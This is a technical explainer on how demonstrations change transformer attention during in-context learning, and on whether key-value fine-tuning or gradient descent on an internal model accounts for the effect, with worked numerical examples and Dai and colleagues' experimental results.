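# How in-context learning changes a transformer's behaviour, and whether fine-tuning key and value weights does the same

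## What demonstrations change in a model whose weights are fixed

In-context learning happens when examples in a prompt improve a language model's performance on a task without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the effect famous with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no worked examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen, using the same weights each time.

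Researchers disagree about how the examples produce the gain inside the model. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge the model already has. Another view is that the examples act as implicit fine-tuning of attention. If so, training two sets of attention weights, the key and value projections, should have much the same effect. Testing that idea requires an exact account of what the examples change, since the weights stay fixed.

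### One prompt and two ways to use the examples

Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. With the template that Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, used for this kind of task, a prompt might run:

> Sentence: The plot never wakes up. Sentiment: negative.
> Sentence: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive.
> Sentence: I would gladly watch it again. Sentiment:

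The first two lines are demonstrations, or worked input-output examples, and the third is the question. The model computes a probability for each possible label, and the more probable label counts as its answer. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the third line, sometimes with an instruction such as "classify the review".

Fine-tuning uses the same two labelled reviews to change the model's weights. It runs the model on the first review with no demonstrations and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. A weight W becomes W − η · ∂L/∂W, where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The process is then repeated with the second review. At test time the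 model gets the zero-shot prompt, and anything it has learned from the two reviews is stored in its weights. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more, whereas Brown and colleagues usually put between 10 and 100 demonstrations in a prompt.

### Inside a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer at a time. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 12,288 numbers.

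A layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between tokens using several heads in parallel. Each head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, called the query, key and value projections. They multiply a token's hidden state to give three shorter vectors, its query, key and value. The match between a token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives. (Many papers also use "query" for the unanswered question at the end of the prompt.)

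To compute the output for one token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one. Each score is the dot product of the current token's query and the scored token's key, divided by a constant that keeps the scores moderate in size. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. Another matrix combines the outputs of all the heads into the layer's attention output.

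The feed-forward part comes next and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their output to the hidden state they received. This addition, called the residual connection, carries a change in one layer's attention output into all the layers above it.

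In models that generate text, a mask blocks attention to later tokens. The demonstrations can therefore affect the hidden states of the question that follows them, but their own hidden states cannot depend on that question.

### Attention with demonstrations is a mixture

Take the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the label. Its query meets two groups of keys, those of the question's own tokens and those of the demonstration tokens. Raise e to each score as before, and let S_X be the total over the question's tokens and S_D the total over the demonstration tokens. Softmax divides everything by S_X + S_D. If we collect the weighted values by group, and inside each group multiply and divide by that group's own total, the head's output becomes

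output = (1 − λ) · (attention over the question's own tokens) + λ · (attention over the demonstration tokens),

where λ = S_D / (S_X + S_D).

λ is the share of attention weight that the demonstrations receive, and each term in brackets is ordinary attention over one group alone. The formula is exact because it keeps the softmax. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived it for prefixes, which are trainable vectors that take the place of a written prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiFICL*, derived it directly for demonstration tokens.

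Suppose the question is a single token with score 0 and value 1, and the only demonstration is a token with score ln 3 and value 5. Without the demonstration, all the attention weight falls on the question token and the output is 1. With the demonstration, the exponentials of the scores are 1 and 3, so the demonstration token receives λ = 3/4 of the attention weight and the output is 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 5 = 4. The demonstration raises the output from 1 to 4 without changing any weight matrix.

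The λ of 3/4 is on the high side. *ICL-R* (Qiu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured λ in a vision-language model that answered questions about images, using 64 samples with eight demonstrations each. λ averaged 0.299, which means the question's tokens kept about 70% of the attention weight on average. It started at 0.535 in the first layer and fell to about 0.25 by the layer the paper numbers 7. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they come from one kind of model on one kind of task and heads varied widely.

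The formula also imposes a restriction, which Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) spelled out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* As long as the hidden states entering a layer are the same, no demonstration can alter the ratio between the question tokens' attention weights, because it only adds a term to the denominator. If the question has a second token with score ln 2, the two question tokens have exponentials 1 and 2, so without the demonstration they get weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the demonstration, with its exponential of 3, reduces these to 1/6 and 2/6, and the second token still gets twice as much weight as the first. A change to W_K could turn this ratio of 1 to 2 into 2 to 1, because it changes the scores themselves.

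### What happens after the first layer

The question's hidden states are the same with or without demonstrations only at the input to the first layer, where they depend only on each token and its position. In that layer, the question's tokens therefore get the same queries, keys and values, and the demonstrations only add keys and values of their own. However, Vaswani and colleagues add a position vector to each token's starting vector, so placing two reviews before the question moves it to later positions and slightly changes its hidden states. The match is exact if the question keeps its positions or if, as in many newer models, scores depend only on the distance between tokens.

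The demonstrations change the question token's attention output in the first layer from 1 to 4, and the residual connection adds that output to the token's hidden state. The feed-forward part also has fixed weights, but it gets a different input and so gives a different result. The question token therefore enters the second layer with a different hidden state, so its query, key and value also change there and in later layers, even though W_Q, W_K and W_V stay the same.

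The mixture formula still holds exactly in every layer after the first, but its term for attention over the question's own tokens no longer equals the zero-shot output, because the query, keys and values that go into it have all changed. The ratio of attention between question tokens is no longer fixed either, since that result assumed unchanged hidden states.

Qiu and colleagues break down the change in attention output between the zero-shot case and the case with demonstrations into four terms that sum to it exactly. One comes from changed attention weights on the question's tokens, one from changed values of those tokens, one from the interaction of these two changes, and one directly from attention to the demonstrations. In the one-token example above, the changed weight contributes −3/4, the direct term contributes 15/4, and the other two are zero, which gives the required 3. In the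 model they tested, all four terms were substantial. The direct term made up 25.1% of the summed magnitudes, changed attention weights 29.2%, changed values 25.7% and the interaction 20.0%. These shares need careful interpretation because the terms partly cancel and the figure for changed attention weights includes the scaling-down by 1 − λ. As one would expect, the direct term's share fell from 28.2% in early layers to 22.1% in late layers, while the share of changed values rose from 21.8% to 28.4%.

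By the middle layers of a model, the question's own hidden states may already carry most of the information the demonstrations provide. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, tested this on translation between English and French. They blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer upwards, which amounts to setting λ to zero in those layers. If the question's hidden states did not yet encode the task at that point, translation would fail. In the 32-layer LLaMA 7B, blocking from early layers did ruin translation, but blocking from around layer 14 when translating into English, or around layer 18 when translating into French, barely reduced performance. When they blocked attention to the whole input, including the source sentence, performance never matched that of the unblocked model, whichever layer they started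 from. This suggests that the upper layers still used the source sentence after they could do without the demonstrations.

In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025), prompts with eight demonstrations produce clearly different hidden states from zero-shot prompts. The change the paper tracks happens mainly in the middle-to-late layers.

### Changed keys and values, or changed projections

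Demonstrations and fine-tuning can both be said to change the keys and values, but they do so in different ways. Keys and values are activations, which the model computes for each prompt and then discards. The projections W_K and W_V are weights, and they apply to every prompt. Key-value fine-tuning trains W_K and W_V by gradient descent and leaves all other weights fixed. Dai and colleagues chose it as the counterpart to in-context learning, reasoning that both directly affect only attention keys and values. They also stated that demonstrations supply additional keys and values, whereas fine-tuning puts its information into the projection matrices.

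In the toy example, suppose that a hidden state is a single number, that the question token starts at 2, and that attention adds its output to the hidden state, with no feed-forward part or other operations. The question token enters the second layer at 3 in the zero-shot case and at 6 with the demonstration. If W_K in the second layer is 0.5, the token's key is 1.5 zero-shot and 3 with the demonstration. If training instead raises this W_K from 0.5 to 1 and there is no demonstration, the hidden state is 3, as in the zero-shot case, but the key is also 3, as it was with the demonstration.

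For this token in this prompt, the demonstration and the trained W_K give the same key. But the trained W_K doubles the second-layer key of every token in every future prompt, including prompts unrelated to film reviews. The demonstration's effect depends on what else the prompt contains and ends when the prompt is removed. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as moving a point through the space of all possible weights, and in those terms a prompt does not move the point.

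Two more differences follow from the layer's design. Key-value fine-tuning adds no tokens, so it has no equivalent of λ, and all the attention weight stays on the question. It also changes every query from the second layer up, even though W_Q stays fixed, because the new projections in the first layer change that layer's attention output and therefore the hidden states used to compute later queries. "Only the keys and values change" is accurate for demonstrations in the first layer, and for fine-tuning if it refers to the matrices being trained, but it is not accurate for either across the whole network.

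### Same answers, same internal states, same mechanism

A claim that fine-tuning "does the same thing" as demonstrations could mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

"The same" could mean that fine-tuning and in-context learning give the same answers. Testing this requires comparing answers item by item, because two methods can have similar accuracy but get different items right. Dai and colleagues compared their restricted fine-tuning with in-context learning on CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Their 2.7-billion-weight model scored 57.1% after fine-tuning and 55.4% with demonstrations. On 56 test items that is 32 correct against 31, but the two sets of correct items need not overlap much. Accuracy can also differ widely between the two methods. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences much like the running example, their 1.3-billion-weight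 model scored 70.5% zero-shot, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations.

Doing the same could also mean that in-context learning and fine-tuning produce similar hidden states, attention outputs or attention weights at each layer for the same question. This is a stricter standard than matching answers, because a model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 return the same label from different final states. Dai and colleagues therefore measured predictions, attention outputs and attention weights separately. It is also unclear how much similarity should count, since two methods that both push a model towards the right label may well have somewhat similar internal states for that reason alone.

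Or it could mean that the two work by the same mechanism, with the same components carrying out the same steps. Similar states are not enough to show this. In the toy example, one key of 3 came from a changed hidden state and the other from a changed weight. Researchers usually tell such cases apart by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what depends on it. Blocking attention to the demonstration returns the first key to 1.5 but leaves the second, which came from the trained W_K, at 3.

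## The view that demonstrations act as implicit fine-tuning of attention

Dai and colleagues proposed the comparison between in-context learning and key-value fine-tuning. They argue that a pretrained language model acts as an optimiser. While it processes the demonstrations, its attention layers produce vectors that serve as gradients, and attention to those vectors changes the model's response to the question much as a gradient step would. They call this implicit fine-tuning. They support it with algebra that rewrites attention to the demonstrations as a change to a weight matrix, and with experiments that compare a model given demonstrations with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples.

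### A trained layer as attention over its training examples

The algebra starts from a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give an output y = Wx. Suppose gradient descent trains this layer on an input x₁. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which measures how fast the loss changes as each output number rises. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product g₁x₁ᵀ, a matrix whose (i, j) entry is the i-th number of g₁ times the j-th number of x₁. A step with learning rate η subtracts ηg₁x₁ᵀ from the starting weights W₀. If we call e₁ = −ηg₁ the error signal, the new weights are W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ.

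Every further training step adds another outer product, so after N steps

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_N x_Nᵀ.

When this matrix multiplies a new input x, each xᵢᵀx is a dot product, which is a single number. The output is therefore

Wx = W₀x + (x₁ · x) e₁ + (x₂ · x) e₂ + … + (x_N · x) e_N.

Everything after W₀x is linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. Each value's weight is the dot product of its key with the query. A trained layer's output can therefore be computed either from its final weights or from its starting weights plus a record of its training. The second way is called the dual form.

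For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and one output starts with weights W₀ = (1, 0) and is trained on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The first training input is (1, 2) with a target of 3. The layer outputs 1, so the gradient with respect to the output is −2, the error signal is 0.2, and the weights become (1.2, 0.4). The second input is (2, 0) with a target of 0.4. The layer outputs 2.4, so the error signal is −0.2 and the weights become (0.8, 0.4). For a new input (3, 1), the final weights give 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. In the dual form, W₀ contributes 3, and the new input's dot products with the two training inputs are 5 and 6, so the output is 3 + 5 · 0.2 − 6 · 0.2, which is also 2.8.

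The mathematics behind this view dates back to at least 1964, when Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr published *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*. They proved that the perceptron, an early one-layer neural network, is equivalent to a method that classifies a new point by comparing it with stored training points. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated the result for the weight matrices of modern networks in terms of keys and values, and said that none of the mathematics was new.

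They also noted that a layer in its dual form keeps every training input and error signal in the sum. Shuffling the stored pairs leaves the output unchanged, although the order of training still matters, because each error signal depends on the weights at that step. In the example above, the second error signal would have been −0.16 without the first step. If a new input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero, so training has no effect on the output.

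Irie and colleagues tested how informative the dot products are by training a small network on images of handwritten digits and storing 384,000 training inputs for each of its layers. For each test image, they added up the dot products for each digit. In the final layer, the digit with the largest total matched the network's answer for 84.7% of the images it classified correctly and 60.1% of those it got wrong. The dual form therefore helps explain what a trained layer does with a new input. However, the derivation holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent and does not yet involve prompts.

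### Attention to demonstrations as a weight update

Dai and colleagues apply the dual form in reverse. They start from attention and look for the weight update it could stand for. Let x′ᵢ be the hidden states of the demonstration tokens and xⱼ those of the question's tokens. Without the softmax and the scaling constant, a head's output for a query q is

output = Σⱼ (W_V xⱼ)(W_K xⱼ · q) + Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ · q).

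Each term is a value multiplied by the dot product of its key with q, so q can come out of both sums as a common factor:

output = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q,

where W_ZSL = Σⱼ (W_V xⱼ)(W_K xⱼ)ᵀ and ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ.

The subscripts stand for zero-shot learning and in-context learning. W_ZSL alone gives the head's output without demonstrations, and the demonstrations have the same effect as adding ΔW_ICL to it. The update is implicit because the model never carries out this addition. W_ZSL depends on the question's own tokens and differs for every question, unlike W₀ in an ordinary layer, which is a stored weight matrix.

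ΔW_ICL has the demonstration keys where the formula for a trained layer has the training inputs, and the demonstration values where that formula has the error signals. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values meta-gradients. On their reading, the model computes these in its ordinary forward pass, whereas fine-tuning computes gradients by back-propagation, from the loss back through the layers.

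The match in form is exact for linear attention, but it is weaker evidence for gradient descent than it may look. An error signal comes from comparing an output with a target, whereas a demonstration value is just W_V times a hidden state, and the derivation contains no target. Any sum of outer products would fit the same template, and Irie and colleagues note that a single weight matrix can be split into such sums in more than one way.

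To call the values error signals, one needs a loss that would produce them. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, point out that Dai and colleagues specified neither the loss nor the training data, and they supply both. For linear attention, with kᵢ and vᵢ as the demonstration keys and values, their loss reduces to

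L = −(1/η) · Σᵢ vᵢ · (W kᵢ).

The gradient of the loss with respect to W is −(1/η) · Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so one gradient descent step with learning rate η adds exactly Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to W, which is ΔW_ICL. The keys are the training inputs and the values are their targets. The loss falls as the dot product between each output Wkᵢ and its target vᵢ increases.

Ren and Liu observe that this loss can fall without limit as W grows, unless something else constrains W. The targets in this loss are whatever vectors W_V produces, which need not correspond to labels such as "positive" or "negative". The gradient does not depend on W, so a layer that already maps every key close to its value gets the same update as one that maps none of them correctly. In ordinary fine-tuning on labels, the error signal shrinks as the correct label's probability approaches 1.

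Ren and Liu also stress that the gradient step acts on the dual model, a separate layer they define for the purpose, not on the language model's own weights. Other researchers look for gradient descent on a small internal model, with the demonstrations' labels as real targets. Dai and colleagues make the stronger claim that demonstrations resemble fine-tuning of the language model itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call this the strong correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent. The dual form alone does not establish this claim, so it needs experimental support.

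### The dropped softmax

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing the softmax is an approximation and call the resulting analysis qualitative. The models in their experiments all use softmax attention.

Approximating softmax attention with linear attention can change the output a good deal. In the one-token example from the previous section, softmax attention gives 1 without the demonstration and 4 with it. Linear attention multiplies each value by its raw score, which gives 0 without the demonstration and 5 · ln 3, or about 5.5, with it. If the prompt contains the same demonstration token twice, the linear output doubles to about 11, while the softmax output rises only to about 4.4 and can never exceed 5, the largest value in the example.

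Ren and Liu restore the softmax by using a kernel, a function that equals a dot product after some transformation φ of its two inputs. The exponential of a dot product is a kernel, because e^(k · q) equals φ(k) · φ(q) for a suitable φ, which turns each vector into a much longer one. Softmax attention is then linear attention on the transformed keys and queries, divided by the sum of the exponentials. Ren and Liu prove that one gradient step on a dual model that uses φ reproduces the output of a softmax attention layer. They confirm this numerically on a one-layer model trained on linear regression, using an approximation to φ.

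Softmax attention can therefore also be read as gradient descent, but its normaliser makes it harder to describe the demonstrations as an update added to a fixed starting point. Linear attention adds the demonstrations' contribution to an unchanged zero-shot output, but softmax attention first multiplies the zero-shot output by 1 − λ, where λ is the demonstrations' share of the attention weight. The normaliser also depends on the question, so the size of the step is not fixed until the question arrives, whereas ordinary fine-tuning ends before the test question appears.

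In a related result for classification, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) show in *Softmax ≥ Linear* that softmax attention can take a gradient step in the transformed space, with a learning rate that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the question. They found evidence of this solution in one-layer transformers trained on an artificial task, a much simpler setting than a pretrained language model. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) has since extended work on implicit updates to the more complicated layers of models such as Llama and Gemma, but it does not derive a single weight change that works for every question.

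### Key-value fine-tuning as the comparison

To test their account on real models, Dai and colleagues needed a form of fine-tuning that resembled in-context learning as closely as possible, which is why they trained only W_K and W_V. If ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the changes that training makes, and X is the matrix whose columns are the question's hidden states, the output of a fine-tuned head without the softmax is

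output = (W_V + ΔW_V) X Xᵀ (W_K + ΔW_K)ᵀ q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_FT) q,

where ΔW_FT collects everything that training adds. In-context learning and fine-tuning now both have the form of W_ZSL plus an update, though the two updates differ in structure: ΔW_ICL comes from the hidden states of the demonstrations, while ΔW_FT acts on those of the question.

They also restricted the training procedure. They trained the model on the same demonstrations, in the same order and with the same template. The model took one gradient step on each example, so 32 demonstrations meant 32 steps. The objective was causal language modelling, or predicting each next token of the text, as in the model's original training.

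Dai and colleagues list four properties that in-context learning and this form of fine-tuning share. Both add an update to W_ZSL, which Dai and colleagues interpret as gradient descent. Both get their information from the same examples. Both process the examples in the same causal order. The attention mask prevents later demonstrations from affecting earlier ones, and training for a single pass prevents later examples from affecting earlier gradient steps. Both directly affect only the attention keys and values. Dai and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to understand in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

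Most of the similarities on this list follow from the design of the comparison, because Dai and colleagues chose the examples, their order and the trained matrices to match. This makes the comparison fairer, but these similarities are not discoveries about in-context learning. Only the shared form of the update comes from the algebra, and it is subject to the difficulties above. An early version of the paper said the "only difference" between the methods was whether the gradients came from forward computation or back-propagation. The published version changed this to the "main difference".

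### Accuracy in the two settings

The experiments used two pretrained GPT-type models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, released with fairseq, a research toolkit from Facebook. They covered six classification datasets, including SST-2 and CB from the previous section. MR, like SST-2, contains film-review text labelled positive or negative, and SST-5 has five grades from "terrible" to "great". Subj contains sentences labelled subjective or objective, and AGNews contains news items labelled with one of four topics. The validation sets range from 56 items for CB to 7,600 for AGNews.

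Prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations. For each dataset and model, Dai and colleagues chose demonstrations with seven random seeds and kept the ones that gave the best in-context accuracy on the validation set. They then trained on those demonstrations with plain stochastic gradient descent, using the learning rate that gave the best fine-tuned accuracy on the same validation set. The selected rates ranged from 0.00016 to 0.2. Because the accuracies below come from the same validation sets, they are probably somewhat too high for both methods. The choice of demonstrations favours in-context learning in particular.

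| Dataset | 1.3B zero-shot | 1.3B fine-tuned | 1.3B in-context | 2.7B zero-shot | 2.7B fine-tuned | 2.7B in-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| SST-5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 90.3 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 80.3 |
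| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Average | 55.4 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 54.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

Both methods improved on zero-shot accuracy in every case, but key-value fine-tuning achieved on average only 44% of the in-context learning gain in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. It outperformed in-context learning only on CB with the larger model, by a single item.

The gap counts against treating this fine-tuning procedure as a substitute for demonstrations, but it does not show that the mechanisms differ, because one could be a weaker version of the other. The fine-tuned figures also seem to depend heavily on details of the training. In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues reported 91.2% accuracy for the larger model on SST-2 after fine-tuning. The published version has 76.9%, with the same zero-shot and in-context figures. Even with the earlier figures,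 in-context learning had the higher average accuracy in both models.

### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues then compared the two methods item by item and layer by layer. They measured agreement in answers with Rec2FTP, short for "recall to fine-tuning predictions". It takes the items that the model gets wrong zero-shot but right after fine-tuning, and gives the share that the model also gets right with demonstrations. The average was 85.6% for the 1.3B model and 89.4% for the 2.7B model. SST-5 had the lowest scores, at 66.7% and 71.6%, and CB reached 100% with the larger model.

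In-context learning thus corrects most of the items that fine-tuning corrects. However, the measure leaves out items that only in-context learning corrects, and these can be the larger group. On SST-2, demonstrations raised the smaller model's accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for fine-tuning.

SimAOU, the "similarity of attention output updates", compares how in-context learning and fine-tuning change the model's internal states. For each question, Dai and colleagues took the attention output of the last token in each layer and rescaled it to a standard length. They then subtracted the zero-shot output from the in-context output and from the fine-tuned output, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. SimAOU is the average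 of these cosines over questions and layers.

The average cosine similarity between the changes that in-context learning and fine-tuning made to attention outputs was 0.186 for the 1.3B model and 0.225 for the 2.7B model. When Dai and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning change with a random one, the averages were 0.002 and −0.001. The two methods therefore shift attention outputs in directions that agree more than chance would predict, although a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. Deutch and colleagues dispute the choice of baseline because they found comparable scores in untrained models.

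SimAM, the "similarity of the attention map", compares attention scores before the softmax. It covers only the scores that the last token gives to the question's own tokens, because the fine-tuned model has no demonstrations to attend to. Dai and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the in-context scores and the model's scores without demonstrations, once before fine-tuning and once after. The similarity should be higher after fine-tuning if fine-tuning moves attention towards the in-context pattern. The average similarity rose from 0.338 to 0.442 in the 1.3B model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the 2.7B model.

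The evidence from attention scores is much more uneven than the averages suggest. AGNews accounts for more than half of the rise in each model, with its score going from 0.152 to 0.496 in the smaller model and from 0.172 to 0.485 in the larger. The average rise over the other five datasets was about 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. In the larger model, the SST-2 score did not change and the CB score fell slightly, from 0.228 to 0.217.

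In the earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues also measured SimAOU and SimAM at each layer, using 50 items from each dataset. Both fluctuated in the lower layers and were more consistently high in the upper ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the implicit update's effects accumulate from layer to layer. The pattern would also fit two different processes that converge on the same label near the output.

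The last comparison tests whether the two methods give weight to the same training tokens. With demonstrations, the attention weights on those tokens can be read directly. A fine-tuned model attends to no training tokens, so Dai and colleagues used a substitute from the dual form, the dot product between a vector recorded from each training token and the corresponding vector for the question. They compared the two rankings of tokens using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the 1.3B model, the correlation averaged 0.193, against 0.000 for a random ranking, and ranged from 0.151 on SST-5 to 0.274 on CB. An average of 0.193 means the two rankings put about 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

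### Attention with momentum

Dai and colleagues also used their account to design a new form of attention. In gradient descent with momentum, each step includes a sum of earlier gradients, with older ones weighted less, which often speeds up training. If attention values act as gradients, a similar sum of earlier values might improve attention, so they added one to the ordinary attention output. For the token at position t, this sum is η^(t−i) · vᵢ added up over all earlier positions i, where vᵢ is the value at position i and η is now a decay factor, so nearby tokens count for more.

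They trained two models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with the extra term and one without. The extra term lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.14 to 15.02 on validation inputs of 1,024 tokens, and gave similar small improvements on shorter inputs. With 32 demonstrations, it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The largest gain was on IMDB film reviews, from 64.0% to 70.3%, and the smallest was on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, from 68.7% to 69.0%.

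Dai and colleagues take these gains as further support for their account, though they describe the design as a preliminary attempt. The support is indirect, because the extra term gives every token a mixture of recent values regardless of its query, and that could help a model whether or not its attention has anything to do with gradient descent. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) also adds momentum to attention, but it treats softmax attention as a gradient step on an energy function and carries the momentum from one step to the next instead of summing over earlier tokens.

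## The view that the model runs a learning algorithm on a small internal model

Dai and colleagues compared demonstrations to fine-tuning the language model itself. Another proposal is that the demonstrations train a much smaller model inside it. On this account, the transformer's hidden states hold a simple predictor, such as a line through some data points, and the layers fit it to the demonstrations during the forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) and *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proposed versions of this idea at about the same time.

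In this proposal, the transformer's own weights stay fixed, and the arithmetic they carry out has the same result as training the small model on the demonstrations by gradient descent.

### A task with known answers

This idea is hard to test with film reviews, because nobody knows what the small model would look like. Most of the research therefore uses linear regression. Each input x is a list of numbers, and its label is y = w · x, where w is a hidden list of weights. The prompt gives several pairs of x and y that share the same w, followed by a new x, and the transformer has to predict its y. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced this set-up, using inputs of 20 numbers and drawing both w and the inputs from a normal distribution.

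If every training prompt has a new w, the transformer cannot store the answer in its weights and has to learn a procedure for making a prediction from the pairs. There are several such procedures in statistics, and each gives an exact number to compare with the transformer's output. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error, and gradient descent approaches that w in steps. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large values in w, which helps when the labels are noisy.

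### One gradient step in one attention layer

von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a single layer of linear attention perform exactly one gradient step. The small model predicts y = Wx and starts from a weight matrix W₀. Its loss is half the average squared error over N demonstrations, so one step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

Each demonstration is one token that contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. The question's token contains the new input x and, in place of a label, −W₀x, which is the small model's starting prediction with its sign reversed. W_K and W_Q keep the input part of a token and set the rest to zero, so keys and queries are inputs. W_V turns a demonstration into W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the small model's error on it. A final matrix multiplies the result by η/N. Only the demonstrations supply keys and values.

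In a simple example, each input is a single number, W₀ = 1 and η = 0.2. The two demonstrations have inputs 1 and 2, both with label 3, and the new input is 3. The small model initially predicts 1 and 2 for the demonstrations, so its errors are −2 and −1. Multiplying each error by its input and adding the results gives −4. The weight therefore changes by −(0.2/2) · (−4) = 0.4, from 1 to 1.4, and the prediction for the new input rises from 3 to 4.2.

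Attention computes the same number differently. The question's token starts as (3, −3). Its query is 3 and the keys are 1 and 2, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are the errors, −2 and −1, and their weighted sum is −6 − 6 = −12. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −1.2. The residual connection adds this to the token's second entry, −3, to give −4.2, and reversing the sign gives 4.2.

The layer changes the data and never computes the new weight of 1.4. It applies the same operation to the demonstration tokens, which lowers their labels from 3 and 3 to 2.6 and 2.2. A second identical layer would then compute errors of −1.6 and −0.2, the same errors a small model with weight 1.4 would make on the original labels, and so would perform a second gradient step.

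In this construction, W_V subtracts the label from a prediction, so the values are errors in the ordinary sense, whereas the values in Dai and colleagues' algebra had no target labels. With no demonstrations in the prompt, this layer has no keys or values, and the prediction stays at 3 whatever W_K and W_V contain. Fine-tuning those two matrices therefore could not replace the demonstrations here.

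Real prompts differ from this arrangement in two ways. First, an input and its label normally occupy separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to combine them. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step, not two. Just before the model's performance jumped, its first layer became highly sensitive to the next token, which suggests that the layer had learned to copy each label next to its input. Second, language models use an attention mask that blocks later tokens, so the first demonstration in the example could attend only to itself, and its label would fall to 2.8 instead of 2.6. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes analyses in which this mask turns the construction into online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time and may not reach the best answer if its step size never shrinks.

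Akyürek and colleagues built their version from four operations: copying numbers between tokens, multiplying, dividing, and applying a linear map. They proved that one transformer layer can perform any one of these. A chain of such layers writes w into the hidden states, computes the error on one demonstration and writes the corrected w back. The number of layers per step does not grow with the length of the inputs. They also gave a construction for ridge regression that updates the exact solution one demonstration at a time, but it requires much larger hidden states.

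### What small trained transformers compute

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts with ten demonstrations. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost matched those of one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate. Because different algorithms can give similar predictions, they also examined the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two performed equally well. When the test inputs covered a wider range than the training inputs, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is strong evidence that the two share a mechanism, though for a very small model.

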